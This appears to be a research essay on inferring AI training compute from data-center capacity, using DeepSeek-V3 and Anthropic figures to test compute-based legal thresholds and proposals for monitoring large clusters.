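Ninety days of training on the whole campus would give about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than ten times what Anthropic says most of its models used. With 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, both common assumptions, the estimate would be 2.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, at least 29 times too high. Anthropic almost certainly didn't train any model this way, but the calculation shows how large the error would be if an analyst inferred the run's size from the site's size.

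The site's capacity is still a correct upper bound on what one run there could use, but treating it as the most likely value would be a mistake.

A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 30% utilisation needs about 43,000 H100e, which is 9% of the campus at the end of 2025. By Nesov's revised guess, Opus 4.x would need only about 5%. One test for matching a model to a site is whether the developer's other sites were too small for the run, and these low figures weaken it. If a model needs 25,000 H100e, nearly every site that Epoch AI associates with Anthropic is big enough, so the analyst has to rely on dates, chip types and contracts.

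### DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek's fleet

DeepSeek's technical report on its DeepSeek-V3 model, from December 2024, is unusually complete. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s and used 2.788 million GPU-hours in all, including post-training. That is about 57 days. It also published the model's parameters, so anyone can count the operations. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

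6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The reported hours are consistent with this. At their peak 16-bit speed, 2.788 million H800-hours would produce about 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the run achieved 33% of that, close to the 35% for Meta's largest Llama 3 model.

But DeepSeek did most of its computation in 8-bit, and its utilisation was 17% of the 8-bit peak. Llama 3 reached the same share of the 8-bit peak while training in 16-bit. DeepSeek may have gained little speed from 8-bit arithmetic, or its gains may have made up for the H800's slower links and for a design that needs more communication between chips. Either way, an analyst who knew the exact GPU-hours and assumed 50% of the 8-bit peak would have estimated 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times too high.

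Estimates of DeepSeek's whole fleet were much larger than 2,048 chips. In January 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, shared about 50,000 Hopper GPUs. It thought these included about 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for sale in China.

The two figures are consistent, because 2,048 is the size of a cluster and 50,000 is the size of a fleet. Many people treated them as a contradiction, and some concluded that DeepSeek was hiding chips. The cluster would have been about 4% of the fleet, similar to the fraction Meta used for Llama 4 Behemoth. The fleet includes H20s, which have only about 15% of an H100's peak speed, so it comes to roughly 24,500 H100e, or 12 times the training cluster.

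DeepSeek calculated a cost of $5.6 million by multiplying its GPU-hours by a rental price of $2 an hour, and stated in its report that this leaves out earlier research and experiments. News outlets often presented the figure as the cost of building the model from scratch.

In late 2024, an analyst with the fleet estimate but no technical report could not have worked out that the run used 2,048 chips. The fleet estimate may well have been right, but inferring the run's size from it would have given a figure about ten times too high.

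### What the gap means for legal thresholds

Several laws use training compute to determine which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models above 10²⁶ FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use 10²⁶.

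In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued for compute thresholds because compute is easy to measure, developers can estimate it before training starts, and it has tracked capability fairly well. They recommended using a threshold only as a first filter to pick out models for closer testing. They expected thresholds to become gradually less effective as better training methods reduced the compute needed for each level of capability.

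The weakening may be faster than they expected. At the threefold yearly improvement Epoch AI has used, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about two years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a faster rate than earlier work, about sixfold a year, which would cut that to 15 months.

Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the 10²⁶ threshold already misses models it was meant to cover. According to IT之家, McCandlish thinks that relying on this threshold alone can leave out quite capable models, and that it had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently.

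A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have excluded DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with about a third of that. It would include any Claude model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, but "considerably less" than 10²⁶ could also mean less than 10²⁵.

Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models show a related problem. Anthropic scored them on its own version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149, although o3 had a worse pretraining loss, nearly identical to that of the older GPT-4o. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that a limit on pretraining loss would therefore block GPT-4.5 but allow o3, the more capable model. A threshold that counted only pretraining compute could have the same effect.

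Which stages of training count toward the compute total matters more now that developers do much more reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. The EU's rules and SB 53 also count later stages, which makes it harder for a developer to stay under the threshold by moving work from one stage to another.

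Outside estimates are too imprecise to enforce any of this. For a known cluster of 100,000 H100s, a reasonable range runs from about 9 × 10²⁵ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which straddles the 10²⁶ threshold. Nesov's two guesses for Opus 4.x fall on opposite sides of it. A regulator would need the developer's logs or the chip-hours recorded by its cloud provider. Heim and Koessler saw verification through cloud providers as one advantage of compute thresholds, since a provider can confirm how much compute a customer used without revealing the customer's methods.

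### Watching large clusters

Some proposals for international agreements would also monitor the hardware itself. backslashN describes one, called Plan A, in which countries could safely publish advances in training methods because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. Anthropic's disclosure made backslashN worry that unmonitored clusters may already be large enough to use such advances. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that secret projects are easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause in AI development under the plan couldn't last as long.

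It's possible to put rough numbers on the worry. This table gives the hardware for a 90-day run in 16-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation. The lower power figure is for Blackwell GPUs in GB200 racks, and the higher one is for H100s:

| Training compute | Computing capacity | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 4,300 H100e | 4–6 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 43,000 H100e | 36–63 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 430,000 H100e | 360–630 MW |

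A 10²⁶ run would therefore fit in a site below 100 MW, and Epoch AI's database is most likely to miss sites that small. A 10²⁵ run would fit in a few rooms of an ordinary data center. Training for 180 days would halve the hardware needed in each case.

The revoked US order shows how hard it is to set a reporting threshold for clusters. It required companies to report large models and any cluster with a peak of 10²⁰ FLOP/s or more, which is about 50,000 H100s in 8-bit. A cluster just below that size, running at 30% of its 16-bit peak, could have trained a model at the 10²⁶ FLOP reporting threshold in about 77 days.

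Nesov was less worried than backslashN. He argued that how much the disclosure matters depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Suppose Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit, and methods that became available later in 2026 make each operation worth about three times as much. A developer with those methods would still need about 10²⁶ FLOP to match Fable 5.0, and more to match Fable 5.2. These numbers are guesses too, but the reasoning is sound, because a fall in the compute needed for last year's model doesn't mean this year's model needs little.

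Hiding 43,000 H100e would also be difficult, because it would take tens of thousands of restricted chips, tens of megawatts of power and enough cooling for them. But it would be far easier than hiding New Carlisle, and 43,000 H100e is only about 0.2% of the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

Large sites still matter for the largest runs. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model until January 2027, and Nesov guesses that the run will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 16-bit. Over 90 days at 40% utilisation, the run would need about 490,000 H100e, or 60% of New Carlisle's current capacity. Very few sites could host it, and satellite images show most of them. If the most dangerous capabilities appear first in models like this, watching large clusters would give some warning.

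Research needs a lot of hardware too. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier with no single run above 10²⁶ FLOP. But he calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments and synthetic data use so much of it. Final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. If that ratio held for a 10²⁶ FLOP run, the developer would need something like 10²⁷ FLOP for research, and a project that size is much harder to hide.

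A developer can skip most of that research by copying someone else's methods or by training on the outputs of a stronger model. This is the weak point in Plan A, which would publish the methods. A secret project would then need only the hardware for the final run, so inspectors would have to find clusters of a few tens of megawatts. Keeping the methods secret would make small clusters less dangerous, but would give up the openness that the plan was supposed to make safe.
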